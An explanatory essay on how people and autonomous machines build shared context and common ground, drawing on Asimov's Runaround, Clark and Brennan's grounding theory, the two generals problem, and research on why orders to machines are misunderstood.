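# Shared context and dialogue in human–machine teams, and whether machines can match human intentions and ethical rules

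## Human–machine teams, orders and common ground

In a human–machine team, people and at least one machine with some autonomy depend on each other's work to do a task. The machine may be a robot, an uncrewed aircraft or a computer program. People tell it what they want and let it decide how to carry out the order. This arrangement has become ordinary. Users of Claude Code, a program that writes and runs software on instruction, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to a 2026 analysis by its maker, the AI company Anthropic. An order rarely contains everything the person means, so the machine has to get the rest elsewhere. Researchers in several fields have asked how much of this missing information conversation can supply, and whether a machine can match human intentions and ethical rules at all.

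Isaac Asimov's short story *Runaround* (1942) illustrates the difficulty. Two engineers, Powell and Donovan, are on Mercury with one modern robot, nicknamed Speedy. They need selenium to repair the failing photo-cell banks that protect their station from the sun, so Donovan sends Speedy to a selenium pool 17 miles away. As Donovan later remembers it, his order names the substance and the place and tells the robot to get it. He doesn't mention urgency because the errand seems to him "pure routine". Five hours later Speedy has not come back, and Donovan's tracking shows the robot circling the pool.

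Asimov's robots obey three laws. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the others. Powell works out that these laws act in Speedy's brain as drives of varying strength. Speedy is an expensive model, so its makers strengthened its drive to protect itself, while Donovan's casual order set up only a weak drive to obey. Carbon monoxide, which corrodes iron, is seeping out near the pool. The danger grows as Speedy approaches, until at a certain distance the two drives cancel out, and Speedy keeps circling the pool at that distance.

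The engineers try adding more carbon monoxide, which only moves the circle. Powell finally breaks the deadlock by walking into the sunlight until he is close to death, which brings the first law into play. Donovan then sends Speedy to another pool with orders to get the selenium "at all cost", and the robot returns in 42 minutes. (Since he changed both the wording and the destination, there is no telling which did the work.)

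In *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) find it ironic that the story is famous for its laws, because they trace the trouble to poor communication. They argue that the conflict between obedience and self-protection would never have arisen if Donovan had said that lives depended on the errand. They rewrite the scene in two ways. In one version, Speedy calls back from the field, reports caustic vapours and declines to go on. Donovan asks whether the robot would fail if it tried, and Speedy answers that it would probably succeed but be damaged. Donovan explains that he and Powell may die without the selenium, and Speedy proceeds. In the other version, they talk before Speedy leaves. Speedy objects that the geological charts show volcanic activity at the pool, and Donovan names other places to look.

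The call from the field could not have happened in Asimov's story, because radio on the sunlit side of Mercury fails beyond two miles. The talk before departure would require Speedy to have charts that show the hazard, but in the original nobody suspects volcanic gas until the engineers reach the scene. Communication is also only part of the problem. As Asimov words the laws, obedience outranks self-protection, so even a casual order should have been enough. It wasn't, because the manufacturer had made Speedy's self-protection so strong. A better conversation would have spared the engineers the effects of that design choice, but it would not have changed the design, so another casual order could cause the same problem.

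### What an order leaves out

Donovan's order is a directive, a term that Briggs and colleagues use for requests, commands and instructions. The intent behind a directive is what the person wants achieved, including limits they leave unsaid. Donovan wanted the selenium back before the banks gave out, and he would presumably have sacrificed the robot to get it, but he stated neither in his order.

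Powell would have understood the same words, because both men knew about the banks and each knew that the other knew. This is common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that partners share and believe they share. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a relay race, in which one runner says "stick" and the next reaches back for the baton. One word is enough because both runners know the routine. Shared context is the part of common ground that concerns the present situation (what is happening, what has changed, what each partner is doing). Speedy knew what selenium was and where to find it, but not that the engineers' lives depended on it, and the engineers did not know about the gas, which Speedy did.

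Some orders break a norm, which is a moral, social or legal rule that people follow and expect others to follow.

Sometimes a machine cannot do what the person asks, because it lacks the knowledge, physical capacity or time. It should report this so that the person can change the plan, as Donovan does in the rewritten scene when he names other places to look.

A capable machine can also misread an order. Briggs and colleagues imagine a contractor who asks a robot for one more plank for the floor. The robot leaves the house and rips a board off the neighbour's fence. This is an error of intent, in which a machine competently carries out an action but has misunderstood what the person wanted. Telling the robot which planks the contractor had in mind would have prevented it.

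If the contractor explicitly asks for a plank from the neighbour's fence, the request is clear, but it seems to break a norm. Briggs and colleagues suggest that the robot could take the contractor's wording as implied consent. That seems generous, given that the fence belongs to the neighbour. Learning more about what the contractor wants will not settle whether the robot should do it, so the robot needs grounds for refusing and a way to refuse.

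These failures can be hard for a machine to tell apart. A person who orders a robot to walk off a cliff may have misjudged the terrain, or may want the robot destroyed. Briggs and colleagues point out that an objection helps in both cases, because it alerts a person who has made a mistake and may protect the robot's owners from someone who wants it destroyed. Speedy's case is closest to an error of intent. The robot could probably have reached the selenium, and no norm forbade the errand, but it misjudged how much the errand mattered. The fit is imperfect, because Speedy ended up doing nothing useful, whereas the plank robot successfully carried out the wrong action.

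### Tool, supervised automation, teammate

A machine can misread an order only if the order leaves it something to decide. Under remote control, the person makes the decisions and the machine is a tool. In *Runaround*, six robots left over from an earlier expedition are close to this, since they will not normally take a step without a human rider. Their makers had hoped this restriction would convince the public that the robots were safe.

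Supervised automation gives the machine more freedom. The person sets the overall goals, monitors the operation and steps in when something abnormal happens. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies study written with military operations in mind, distinguishes teams from other arrangements by interdependence. A soldier's rifle, helmet and map improve the soldier's performance but are not teammates. People who report separately to an officer and receive separate orders are not a team either. On this view, a machine is a teammate when it has some autonomy and it and its partners depend on each other's work. The study also cites work at NASA whose first requirement for such teams is two-way communication about the mission's goals and the reasons for them.

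More autonomy does not by itself turn a machine into a teammate. The National Academies committee divides autonomy into two questions, "autonomy from whom, and autonomy to do what". Its example is space hardware that puts itself into a safe mode when it detects a fault, which takes a good deal of autonomy but no teamwork. In their survey *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) likewise rate autonomous systems high on autonomy and low on human involvement, and human–machine teaming high on collaboration but only low to medium on autonomy.

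In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, with a human operator on board to catch the car's failures. According to Lawless, Mittu and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and Human-Machine Teams*, the car detected the pedestrian six seconds before the impact and selected emergency braking 1.3 seconds before it, but the emergency brakes were not operational. The operator took hold of the steering wheel less than a second before the impact and began braking a second after it. Nobody had programmed the car to tell her what it had detected. Lawless and colleagues estimate that it could have done so almost five seconds before she became aware of the danger. They also judge that the car "performed appropriately", which is generous given that it could not brake. Their point about the missing warning still holds, because the operator needed that information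 to step in.

The military example dates from early October 2026, when the pilot of an F-22 fighter took control of an uncrewed YFQ-44A aircraft in flight for the first time, as D'Urso (2026) reported in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*. The pilot acted as an airborne "quarterback" and gave the other aircraft high-level directives, according to Stassis (2026) in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*. This differs from flying a drone by remote control. At the aircraft's first flight test a year earlier, its manufacturer, Anduril, had stressed its semiautonomous piloting, according to Losey (2025) in *Anduril’s drone wingman begins flight tests*. But high-level directives suit supervised automation just as well as teaming. To be a full teammate, such an aircraft would also have to send back something that could change the pilot's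 mind, such as news that the target has moved or an objection to the order.

With software agents, the same program can move between these roles. By default, a person must approve each action that Claude Code takes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the program run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They have moved from approving every step to watching the program work, which is supervision in the classic sense. On complex tasks, the program also pauses to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. When people do interrupt, the most common reason, at 32%, is to supply missing technical context or corrections, though the percentages for these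 reasons are approximate because Anthropic used its own model to classify them. A person and a program that stop each other to exchange missing information are doing at least some of what teammates do.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in 2021 that calling machines teammates misleads users about what they are getting. He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make plain that the machine serves the person's goals. The National Academies committee conceded that the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of being effective teammates, but kept the word as a description of what designers should aim for. It denied that the word implies equality, since military teams have long included animals. In the committee's view, an AI teammate need not mean any loss of human control, because whether there is a team is a separate question from who commands whom. Tsamados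 et al. (2024) go further and argue that human control itself is better understood as a product of collaboration among several agents than of exclusive human supervision. Much of this dispute is about a label and makes little difference to understanding orders, since a machine that asked Donovan how badly he needed the selenium would have done just as well whether it was called a supertool or a teammate.

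### Where the question comes from

The idea of common ground comes from research on conversation, especially by the psychologist Herbert Clark, who studied how much coordination two people need just to talk. *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* (Brennan, 1998) applied this approach to people communicating with computers and with each other through them. Klein and colleagues extended Clark's account to relay teams, highway traffic and football coaching, but cautioned that the analogy with conversation misses some aspects of coordination, including following a plan and taking direction from a leader. Findings about chat between equals therefore need testing before anyone applies them to a commander giving orders to a machine.

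In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) describe an aircraft with ice on its wings. The automation compensates for the uneven lift without alerting the crew, who may learn of the problem only when the system is near the limit of what it can correct, and then take over too late. Klein, Woods and colleagues therefore ask that partners be able to predict and redirect each other, maintain common ground and commit themselves to working together. They thought no machine available in 2004 or expected soon could fully make such a commitment as people do. A later review by O'Neill and colleagues, *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, gathered 76 empirical articles on machines as partners, though Chen and colleagues note that most of the studies took place in laboratories and have limited application outside them.

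Machine ethics, the study of how to build moral reasoning into machines, began with the question of which rules a machine should obey. Asimov's laws influenced some of its early discussions. Briggs and colleagues describe several approaches. Some researchers place an "ethical governor" on top of a robot's other systems, where it can veto actions that break a rule. Others have machines learn acceptable behaviour by observing people. These machines may behave well, but Briggs and colleagues object that they cannot justify a decision by citing a principle, since they have never represented one. This matters when a person asks such a machine why it refused an order.

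*Human-Machine Shared Contexts*, edited by Lawless, Mittu and Sofge (2020), brings these lines of work together. Its contributors debate whether machines should talk only among themselves, only with people, or with both, and how. They also ask whether people and machines can construct a context together or whether each merely forms its own picture of events. In the editorial that preceded the book, Lawless and colleagues admitted that it was not yet settled what shared context means computationally, or whether it affects how systems perform. The Uber crash gave them a reason to want machines that speak to people. But they also raised the possibility that situations in war or on the road will come to change faster than people can follow, so that AI systems alone must determine what is going on. Machines would then have most of their useful conversations with each other, and the person who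 gave an order might learn how they had understood it only after they had carried it out.

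## How common ground is built, checked and repaired

People in conversation check as they go how a partner took their words, so they seldom have to wait for the outcome to find out. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call this grounding, the process by which partners establish that they have understood something well enough for their purpose. In their main example, taken from a recorded conversation, a man they call Alan asks a woman they call Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She pauses and repeats "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers "no". Clark and Brennan argue that Alan had asked his question only once Barbara had shown that she knew what he meant, not as soon as he uttered it.

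On this account, every contribution to a conversation has two phases. In the presentation phase, Alan says something, assuming that he can believe Barbara understands him if she gives him strong enough evidence. In the acceptance phase, she gives that evidence, assuming that he will conclude she understands once he registers it. When he stops speaking, she may not have noticed that he said anything, may have noticed without catching the words, may have caught the words without grasping what he meant, or may have understood him. She can be in different states for different parts of one sentence. Barbara apparently understood the beginning but heard the end without understanding it, so she queried just the last three words.

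These states describe what the listener believes about her own understanding, and she can be wrong. Clark and Brennan borrow an exchange from the Marx Brothers in which Groucho tells Chico that he wants him to meet Mr. Jones, and Chico asks where. Chico heard every word and wrongly thinks he has understood. The robot that ripped a board off the neighbour's fence made the same kind of mistake, but Chico's question revealed his at once, while the robot gave no sign of its mistake until it took the board.

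Clark and Brennan argue that speakers look for positive evidence that they have been understood, rather than assuming so unless they notice signs of trouble. If they relied on silence, they would accept much that they had no reason to accept. Positive evidence may be an acknowledgement such as "uh huh" or a nod, a fitting next turn such as an answer to a question, or unbroken attention.

Clark and Brennan argue that this does not start an endless regress, in which even "uh huh" would need its own acknowledgement. They say a fitting answer or a steady gaze is not a separate utterance waiting for acceptance. An answer shows understanding while carrying the conversation forward. When a machine receives an order, its fitting next turn is often the action itself, which is excellent evidence of understanding but may come too late to be useful.

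Partners stop checking when they both believe they have understood each other "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". A telephone number is useless if one digit is wrong, so callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back more than 70% of the time. An expert explaining how to assemble a pump named one part, waited for an "okay", and only then told the novice where to put it. Partners can also hold different standards. A father teaching a five-year-old to work a machine may keep testing long after the child is satisfied. People who give orders to machines usually have the stricter standard too.

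Clark and Brennan think people minimise the work that both partners do between the start of a contribution and its acceptance, whereas older theories asked speakers to produce utterances that a listener would understand fully and at once. This explains a lot of imprecise speech. One speaker in an experiment, unsure how to identify an abstract figure, called it "the person ice skating that has two arms?" in a questioning tone and left the partner to confirm the description or offer a better one. Rough wording is efficient as long as the listener helps to settle what is meant, which a machine given an equally rough order may never do.

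### What the channel makes cheap or costly

Clark and Brennan list eight properties of a medium that affect grounding, and they rate seven media on them, including face-to-face conversation, the telephone and email. The table below applies their definitions to three channels common in human–machine work, for partners in different places: a command typed into a chat window, a voice radio that carries one speaker at a time, and a shared map display that everyone can mark but that has no voice link.

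| Property | Typed command | Radio link | Shared screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copresence: partners share the same surroundings | No | No | No |
| Visibility: they can see each other | No | No | No |
| Audibility: they can hear timing and intonation | No | Yes | No |
| Cotemporality: messages arrive about when the sender produces them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Simultaneity: both can send at once | No | No | Yes |
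| Sequentiality: turns stay in order | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reviewability: the receiver can go back to a message | Yes | No | Yes |
| Revisability: the sender can correct a message before sending it | Yes | No | Yes |

A missing property usually makes some way of grounding harder. Clark and Brennan distinguish eleven burdens, which they call costs. The speaker has to formulate and produce an utterance, and the listener has to receive and understand it. The other seven fall on both: starting up, delays, badly timed replies, changing speakers, showing things, mistakes, and repairs (finding and correcting misunderstandings).

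The sender of a typed command can revise it easily, but the recipient can't easily interrupt. A listener on the telephone can say "okay" at exactly the right word, while someone at a keyboard can't, and may disrupt the other person's typing by trying. When changing speakers takes effort, people try to do more in each turn, so a typed order is likely to be long and to go unchecked until the end. On the radio, partners can hear a hesitation and correct a slip within seconds, but they have to say "over" to hand over the channel, and they have no record to consult afterwards.

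The shared screen seems to offer the most, but it does not show who has looked at it, which is a serious gap. Klein and colleagues describe an army exercise in which a brigade commander heard about a critical event on his radio and saw it appear on his staff's large shared display. He could not tell whether one staff member had noticed the change, so he radioed that person to point it out. The US Department of Defense had wanted such displays, which it called a "common operating picture", to provide common ground, but the commander still had to use the radio to get evidence that the staff member had seen the change.

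### Common ground as a set of possibilities

Clark and Brennan describe a process, and philosophers have tried to say more exactly what partners have once it has worked. The best-known proposal is Robert Stalnaker's. His *Common Ground* (2002) models the information that partners take for granted as a set of possible worlds, each a complete way things might be. This "context set" contains every world compatible with what the partners jointly accept.

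The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) uses an example to illustrate the view that asserting something narrows the set of worlds the speakers treat as possible. Two people planning their day wonder whether it will rain and whether it will be warm enough to swim, which gives four kinds of world. They agree that it will stay dry, and this rules out the two rainy kinds. Then one of them reads a forecast of 24°C and tells the other, which also rules out the dry but cold worlds.

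In the model, partners can also differ about what is common ground. Stalnaker calls each partner's view of it the speaker's presuppositions. The worlds actually open between them are all those that at least one partner's view leaves open, so something is common ground only if every partner takes it to be.

Klein and colleagues report a flight-simulator study in which pilots and software lost common ground. A pilot has programmed an approach to one runway and several altitude limits. Air traffic control switches the flight to another runway, and when the pilot enters the change, the software deletes the altitude limits along with the old runway. The pilot still believes the limits are in force. If the software's settings count as its view, that view no longer includes the limits, so they are no longer common ground, and the pilot doesn't know it. The only sign is that two indications disappear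 from the display. Four of the 18 experienced pilots in the study never noticed or understood what the software had done, and 12 of the other 14 could not recover before the aircraft broke the limits.

The context set has two weaknesses as a model of orders. First, it does not distinguish common ground from information that people merely happen to share, so two people who have each read the forecast in private have the same set of worlds as two people who have discussed it. Second, an order is not a claim about how the world is, so it is not obvious how it would shrink the set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal to add a separate "to-do list" for commands, but calls such repairs ad hoc.

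In a later refinement, Stalnaker defined common ground in terms of acceptance, which means treating something as true whether or not one believes it. This definition suits machines rather well, because a navigation program can treat a road as closed after the driver reports it, without anyone having to settle whether the program believes anything.

### Why no number of acknowledgements is enough

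To separate common ground from accidental sharing, Stalnaker adds levels. Something is common belief in a group if all its members believe it, all believe that all believe it, and so on without end. Computer scientists use the same definition with knowledge in place of belief. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, write Eφ for "everyone in the group knows φ" and define common knowledge, Cφ, as an endless conjunction:

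Cφ = Eφ and EEφ and EEEφ and so on

The higher levels sometimes determine what people are able to do. Suppose a girl and a boy both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's forehead. Both know that at least one of them is muddy. But for all the girl knows, her own forehead is clean and the boy sees no mud, so she does not know that he knows at least one of them is muddy.

Now their father announces to both of them that at least one is muddy, and asks each whether they can prove their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. The girl then reasons that the boy would have said yes if he had seen a clean forehead, so hers must be muddy, and he reasons the same way about his. When the father asks again, both say yes. Each child could already see that at least one of them was muddy, but the announcement let each know that the other knew it too. Telling each child in private would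 not have helped.

Halpern and Moses use a puzzle about two generals to show how hard it is to achieve common knowledge by sending messages. The generals are on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but either will lose if he attacks alone, so neither will attack unless he is sure the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends word to attack at dawn, and the message arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so B sends back an acknowledgement. That arrives too, but B doesn't know that it did, and he knows A won't attack without it. So A has to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on without end.

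To prove that it never ends, suppose some scheme lets the generals attack safely after a certain number of deliveries, and take the smallest number that is ever enough.

1. The number cannot be zero, because then B would never have heard of the plan.
2. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would also attack if the messenger had lost it.
3. The generals only ever attack together, so the intended receiver would attack without it as well.
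4. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and a smaller number would have been enough, which contradicts the starting assumption.

Each delivery adds at most one level of "A knows that B knows", and common knowledge requires all the levels. Halpern and Moses show more generally that where any message might fail to arrive, communication cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so without it, even if every message does arrive. Under any correct protocol, therefore, the generals never attack. A pilot and an uncrewed aircraft on a radio link that an enemy can jam are in the same position, however many times each confirms the other's last message.

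Yet people can arrange lunch by email, partly because, unlike the generals, they don't insist on certainty. Suppose General A decides to attack regardless and sends three messengers, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of capture. The chance that he attacks alone is then one in a thousand, and many commanders have accepted worse odds. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* (2002) cautions that in the situations the puzzle represents, the chance of losing a message is often hard to quantify.

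Halpern and Moses define states weaker than common knowledge that real systems can reach, such as the knowledge partners need to act within a fixed time of each other instead of at the same instant. They also suggest that partners may safely treat something as common knowledge if nothing they will ever encounter contradicts it.

Partners can also reach common ground without going level by level. In an example of Stalnaker's, when the lights go out on two people in the same room, each sees it and sees that the other does too, so they need no messages. Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, thinks common ground usually forms this way. He counts 30 separate propositions in the first four levels of the endless definition for two people, and more than 11,000 for a party of ten, which nobody could keep in their head. Following the philosopher David Lewis, he says that partners need only one shared basis,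 such as an agreement they have made aloud. The basis has to be evident to each of them, show each that it is evident to the others, and show each the fact in question. A radio message is a poor basis unless sender and receiver can both count on its arrival.

Finally, partners in most joint work can repair a misunderstanding after it surfaces. The generals are stuck largely because a dawn attack would give them no chance to do so.

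### The Basic Compact

If common ground is always imperfect, partners need a way to keep it good enough. Klein and colleagues describe one they call the Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to take on the work of coordination. The partners give up some of their own short-term goals for the sake of the joint activity, try to catch and correct any loss of common ground, and tell each other before they drop out. The compact underpins the other requirements Klein and colleagues set for joint work, which are predictability, common ground and openness to redirection.

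They illustrate this with a convoy of two cars, adapted from the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque. Bob wants to follow Alice home from a party because he doesn't know the way. He could just follow her car, but she might speed through traffic and lose him. Suppose instead that a third person tells Alice about the plan, and Bob isn't sure whether she agreed to it. When she turns down a series of side streets, he may decide she is lost and leave, and she will circle back to look for him. If he takes a wrong turn, she may decide he now knows his way and drive off. If they had agreed directly with each other, Alice would drive more slowly and avoid complicated shortcuts, and each would have to signal before leaving. Bob would also have less reason to think she was lost when she turned down a side street.

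Klein and colleagues, following Clark, use the term "joint action ladder" for the steps a signal between partners must pass through. The recipient attends to the signal, perceives its contents, understands it and acts on it. These are Clark and Brennan's states of understanding with action added at the top. It is mostly safe to infer a lower step from a higher one, since someone who acts on a message has probably read it. (The plank robot shows that this inference can fail, because it acted on an order that it had misunderstood.) Inferring a higher step from a lower one is risky, because the recipient may not have read a message that was sent, or may not have understood one that they read.

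Many breakdowns happen when one partner wrongly believes that the other knows something. The other doesn't realise that they should know it, so they never ask, and their silence seems to confirm that they know. In one flight simulation, a crew could not tell whether a wing tank was leaking or a fuel gauge was faulty. The captain realised that a leak would unbalance the aircraft, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, "Are you having any trouble?" The first officer said no. His answer was honest, but it misled the captain, and the crew took another ten minutes to establish that the leak was real. The first officer explained afterwards that the aircraft had been handling badly, but he didn't count this as trouble because he was managing to keep it level, and he assumed that the others already knew about the leak.

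Klein and colleagues doubt that reporting back helps much. In another of their cases, one of them asked an assistant to send the presentation he had given in Scotland to a colleague who was going to give it in Vienna. She sent the slides without the file of handouts, because to her the slides were the presentation. Since she saw no ambiguity in the request, she had no reason to spell out how she had interpreted it. Klein and colleagues think it would have worked better to tell her that the purpose was for the colleague to run the same programme in Vienna.

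They list six activities by which teams support their common ground:

1. preparing together, so that everyone starts with the same information and routines;
2. adding clarifications and reminders during the work, sometimes just to give others a chance to challenge an assumption;
3. telling partners about changes that happened out of their view or while they were busy;
4. watching partners for signs that common ground is breaking down;
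5. noticing anomalies that suggest it has been lost;
6. repairing the loss.

A flight from Dallas to Miami shows what happens when one of these is missing. The airline's dispatcher saw a line of thunderstorms, agreed a new route with the captain and cleared it with air traffic control. He then turned to the other 30 or so aircraft in his charge. Controllers at the next centre, who did not have full weather information, put the flight back on its original route. The captain agreed because he assumed they knew about the storms. The aircraft circled south of the storms until it ran low on fuel, and the crew decided to fly through them. Preparation had gone well, and the dispatcher had explained his reasons to the captain. But nobody passed those reasons on to the second centre, and nobody told the dispatcher that the flight was back on its original route.

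### Which of these a machine can manage

Klein and colleagues held that the machines of 2004 could not be full members of the compact, but they could imagine later ones joining it as a young child might, taking words literally and missing nuance. Some of the requirements are much harder to meet than others, so it helps to consider them separately.

Redirection is probably the easiest of these to achieve. Designers can put limits on a program's behaviour in a layer outside the program, where people can change them while it runs and a faulty or malicious program cannot exempt itself. Giving notice before dropping out also looked feasible early on, and by 2004 researchers had built models of teamwork in which a failing software agent notifies the others.

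Predictability is harder to achieve because it conflicts with other things people want. A program that adapts to its user becomes less predictable, and the user may then be reluctant to adapt to it. Reporting trouble is also difficult. Designers usually add an alarm that sounds at some threshold, but they nearly always set the threshold so low that the alarm becomes a nuisance or so high that it comes too late. Klein and colleagues mention one group that did better with signals the operator feels, since these do not interrupt other work.

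The hardest part is understanding the person. Klein and colleagues give the example of a navigation service that can find the fastest or shortest route but not the least confusing one, because that depends on what the traveller already knows and which landmarks she would recognise. The example is dated, since a chatbot can now ask her which roads she knows and write directions around them, but whether it will ask unprompted is a question for experiments. Several of the ten challenges that Klein, Woods and colleagues published the same year also concern the human partner. To meet them, a machine must model its partners' intentions, interpret their signals, negotiate goals with them and help direct their attention, without making coordination take more effort than it is worth.

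Wray, Kirk and Folsom-Kovarik (2022), in *Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming*, try to locate the weak points more exactly for military teams. They sort common ground by time and by source. The time categories are what the partners bring with them, what has happened between them so far, and the current state of the activity. The sources are personal and communal. Personal common ground comes from what the partners have seen and done together. Communal common ground is what people of their training and background can be expected to know, including common sense, facts, procedures and norms.

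In their example, an operator and a software agent are watching an airspace. The agent assigns a friendly aircraft, hawk1, to go and identify a possibly hostile one, which the display labels track 313. The operator sends hawk1 on a routine patrol instead. There are several possible reasons for this:

- The operator may have overlooked track 313 on a busy screen, which is a difference about the current state. The agent should point it out.
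- The operator may know that someone has already targeted track 313 and expect it to be gone soon. The agent lacks this information, and could wrongly conclude from the patrol order that track 313 is friendly.
- New tactics may tell crews to ignore aircraft that are not heading towards friendly forces, while the agent still follows the old ones. This is a difference in what the partners brought with them. Settling the case of hawk1 will not help for long, because the same disagreement will return until someone updates the agent's procedures.

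Wray and colleagues judge the two most acute gaps to be the thin common ground with which people and machines begin and the difference in how they perceive a situation. These ratings are informed opinion rather than measurement, based on the researchers' own experience, talks with other specialists and documents such as procurement requirements. They also assume trained personnel, whose military training gives them many facts and conventions that a member of the public talking to a household robot would not have.

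Wray and colleagues propose to fix this with an agent that keeps three models, called Me, They and We. Me holds what the agent takes to be true. They holds what it estimates the operator knows, allowing for human attention and memory. We records where the two agree and where they may not. On seeing the patrol order, such an agent would suspect that the operator had missed track 313, and would point out the track instead of arguing about hawk1. It would also have to let many discrepancies pass, since an operator who had to settle all of them would get nothing else done. The proposal is a hypothesis, and it depends heavily on They being accurate. An agent with a wrong model of the operator could make the same mistake as the fuel-leak crew and treat silence as proof that the operator knows.

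Clark doubts more generally that people can have much common ground with chatbots. People build personal common ground from shared experiences, and chatbots have no childhoods, hobbies or home towns. People infer communal common ground from membership of a community, such as that of dentists or electrical engineers, and in Clark's view the only community a chatbot shares with its users is that of English speakers. A nuclear physicist will therefore wonder whether she can talk to it about quarks as she would to a colleague. Clark's doubt seems too strong as a claim about what chatbots can discuss, since current models discuss quarks well, but the physicist can't tell that in advance. When a colleague mentions his doctorate, she can infer many other things he knows, and nothing about a chatbot supports the same kind of inference. Programs that store past conversations could at least use them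 to build personal common ground.

### Whether the idea explains anything

Some researchers who study people at work think that "common ground" labels success without explaining it. *Dissecting Common Ground* (Koschmann, LeBaron and colleagues, 2001) examined how a surgical team working with an endoscopic camera repaired a misunderstood reference. It found Clark's vocabulary useful but raised questions about how to interpret his model. *Reconsidering Common Ground* (Koschmann and LeBaron, 2003) tried to apply the two-phase account to a recording of an abdominal operation and ran into difficulties. It concluded that common ground was "a confusing metaphor rather than a useful explanatory mechanism" and advised researchers to describe joint activity without it. Koschmann's 2016 commentary, *The Trouble with Common Ground*, argues that Clark's model does not adequately explain how meaning emerges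 step by step as people interact.

Carroll, Rosson and colleagues (2006), in *Awareness and teamwork in computer-supported collaborations*, criticize the idea that teams work well because their members have knowledge in common. Members of real teams have different jobs and know different things, which is usually the reason for having a team. Groups tend to discuss what everybody already knows and fail to share the rest, so common knowledge can do harm. Much of the evidence for the idea also comes from students doing short laboratory tasks, or from military drills with fixed roles. A committee designing a town park has to work out its goals and roles as it goes, over months. Carroll and colleagues think the members of such a committee share an activity more than a set of concepts.

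Nova, Sangin and Dillenbourg, in *Reconsidering Clark's Theory in CSCW*, defend Clark against the charge that his account of common ground puts too much weight on what is in people's heads and too little on the situation they are in. They argue that most of the criticism applies to his analysis of spoken conversation and not to his broader theory of joint action. Despite their complaint, Carroll and colleagues keep common ground as one of four ingredients of teamwork, provided it is understood as a continuing process of testing and signalling what people share. Klein and colleagues also see it as a continuing process, and add that partners need not think alike and that differences between them may improve the work.

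Koschmann's objection is harder to dismiss, because anyone can say after a failure that common ground was missing, and saying so adds little. The idea is more useful when it helps someone predict what will happen or find what went wrong. Clark and Brennan predict that people will establish common ground in whatever way takes the least joint effort in the medium they are using, and an experiment could disprove this. Engineers can use Wray and colleagues' scheme as a list of places to search when an operator overrules an agent.

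The objection that common ground is hidden in people's heads is also weaker when one partner is a machine, because the machine's half is on record. Nobody can inspect a surgeon's mind to see which artery she thought her colleague meant, but in the runway case the software either contained the altitude limits or did not, and a display listing them would have let the pilot check.

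## Why a one-way command is ambiguous

Many orders to machines are one-way commands, sent through a channel that carries no reply. The machine cannot question the order, and the sender cannot see how the machine understood it. Success therefore depends on the order's wording and the context the two sides already share.

Suppose a coordinator in a flooded town texts a driverless truck, "Take the spare pump to the next bridge." The truck can load and unload itself but cannot reply. A colleague standing beside her would probably manage this without trouble, but the truck may choose the wrong bridge or drive over a garden that nobody told it to avoid. There may no longer be a spare pump. The truck may also treat an emergency as a routine delivery, or arrive after the river has covered the bridge.

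Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, draws on nine fields, from information theory to social psychology, to work out where in an exchange such errors arise. Write M for the meaning the speaker wanted to convey and M̂ for the meaning the listener arrived at. A misunderstanding has occurred when

d(M, M̂) ≥ τ

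where d measures how far apart the two meanings are and τ is the smallest difference that matters. A difference matters if it would lead the listener to do, promise or conclude something other than what the speaker sought. If the depot holds two identical spare pumps and the truck takes the one the coordinator wasn't thinking of, there is no misunderstanding. If it drives to the wrong bridge, there is one, even if nobody ever finds out. Abbaschian does not specify how to calculate d, so the formula makes the definition more exact without giving anyone a way to measure misunderstandings.

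The taxonomy lists eleven ways for communication to fail and assigns each to one of eight points in the exchange.

| Point in the exchange | Mechanism | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Forming the intent | Intent underspecification | The speaker has not settled what they want |
| Estimating what the partner knows | Common-ground overestimation | Someone treats knowledge as shared when it is not |
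| Estimating what the partner knows | Perspective-taking failure | Someone could take the other's viewpoint into account but doesn't |
| Choosing words | Encoding ambiguity | The words allow two readings and the listener picks the wrong one |
| Sending the message | Channel and medium distortion | The medium removes, delays or alters information |
| Settling references and assumptions | Referential misalignment | The partners connect the same words to different things |
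| Settling references and assumptions | Presupposition mismatch | The words take for granted something the listener does not share |
| Interpreting the message | Pragmatic inference failure | The listener gets an implied meaning wrong |
| Interpreting the message | Illocutionary force mismatch | The listener mistakes one kind of act for another, such as a question for a request |
| Judging the speaker | Attributional distortion | The listener blames the speaker's character or motives for an unclear message |
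| Repairing | Repair failure | Nobody checks, asks or corrects |

Eight of these mechanisms usually create a misunderstanding. Channel distortion and attributional distortion usually make an existing one worse. Repair failure determines whether anyone catches it, and a one-way command guarantees repair failure because the channel does not allow repair. People rely heavily on repair in conversation. Abbaschian cites a survey of twelve languages in which speakers started a repair about once every 1.4 minutes.

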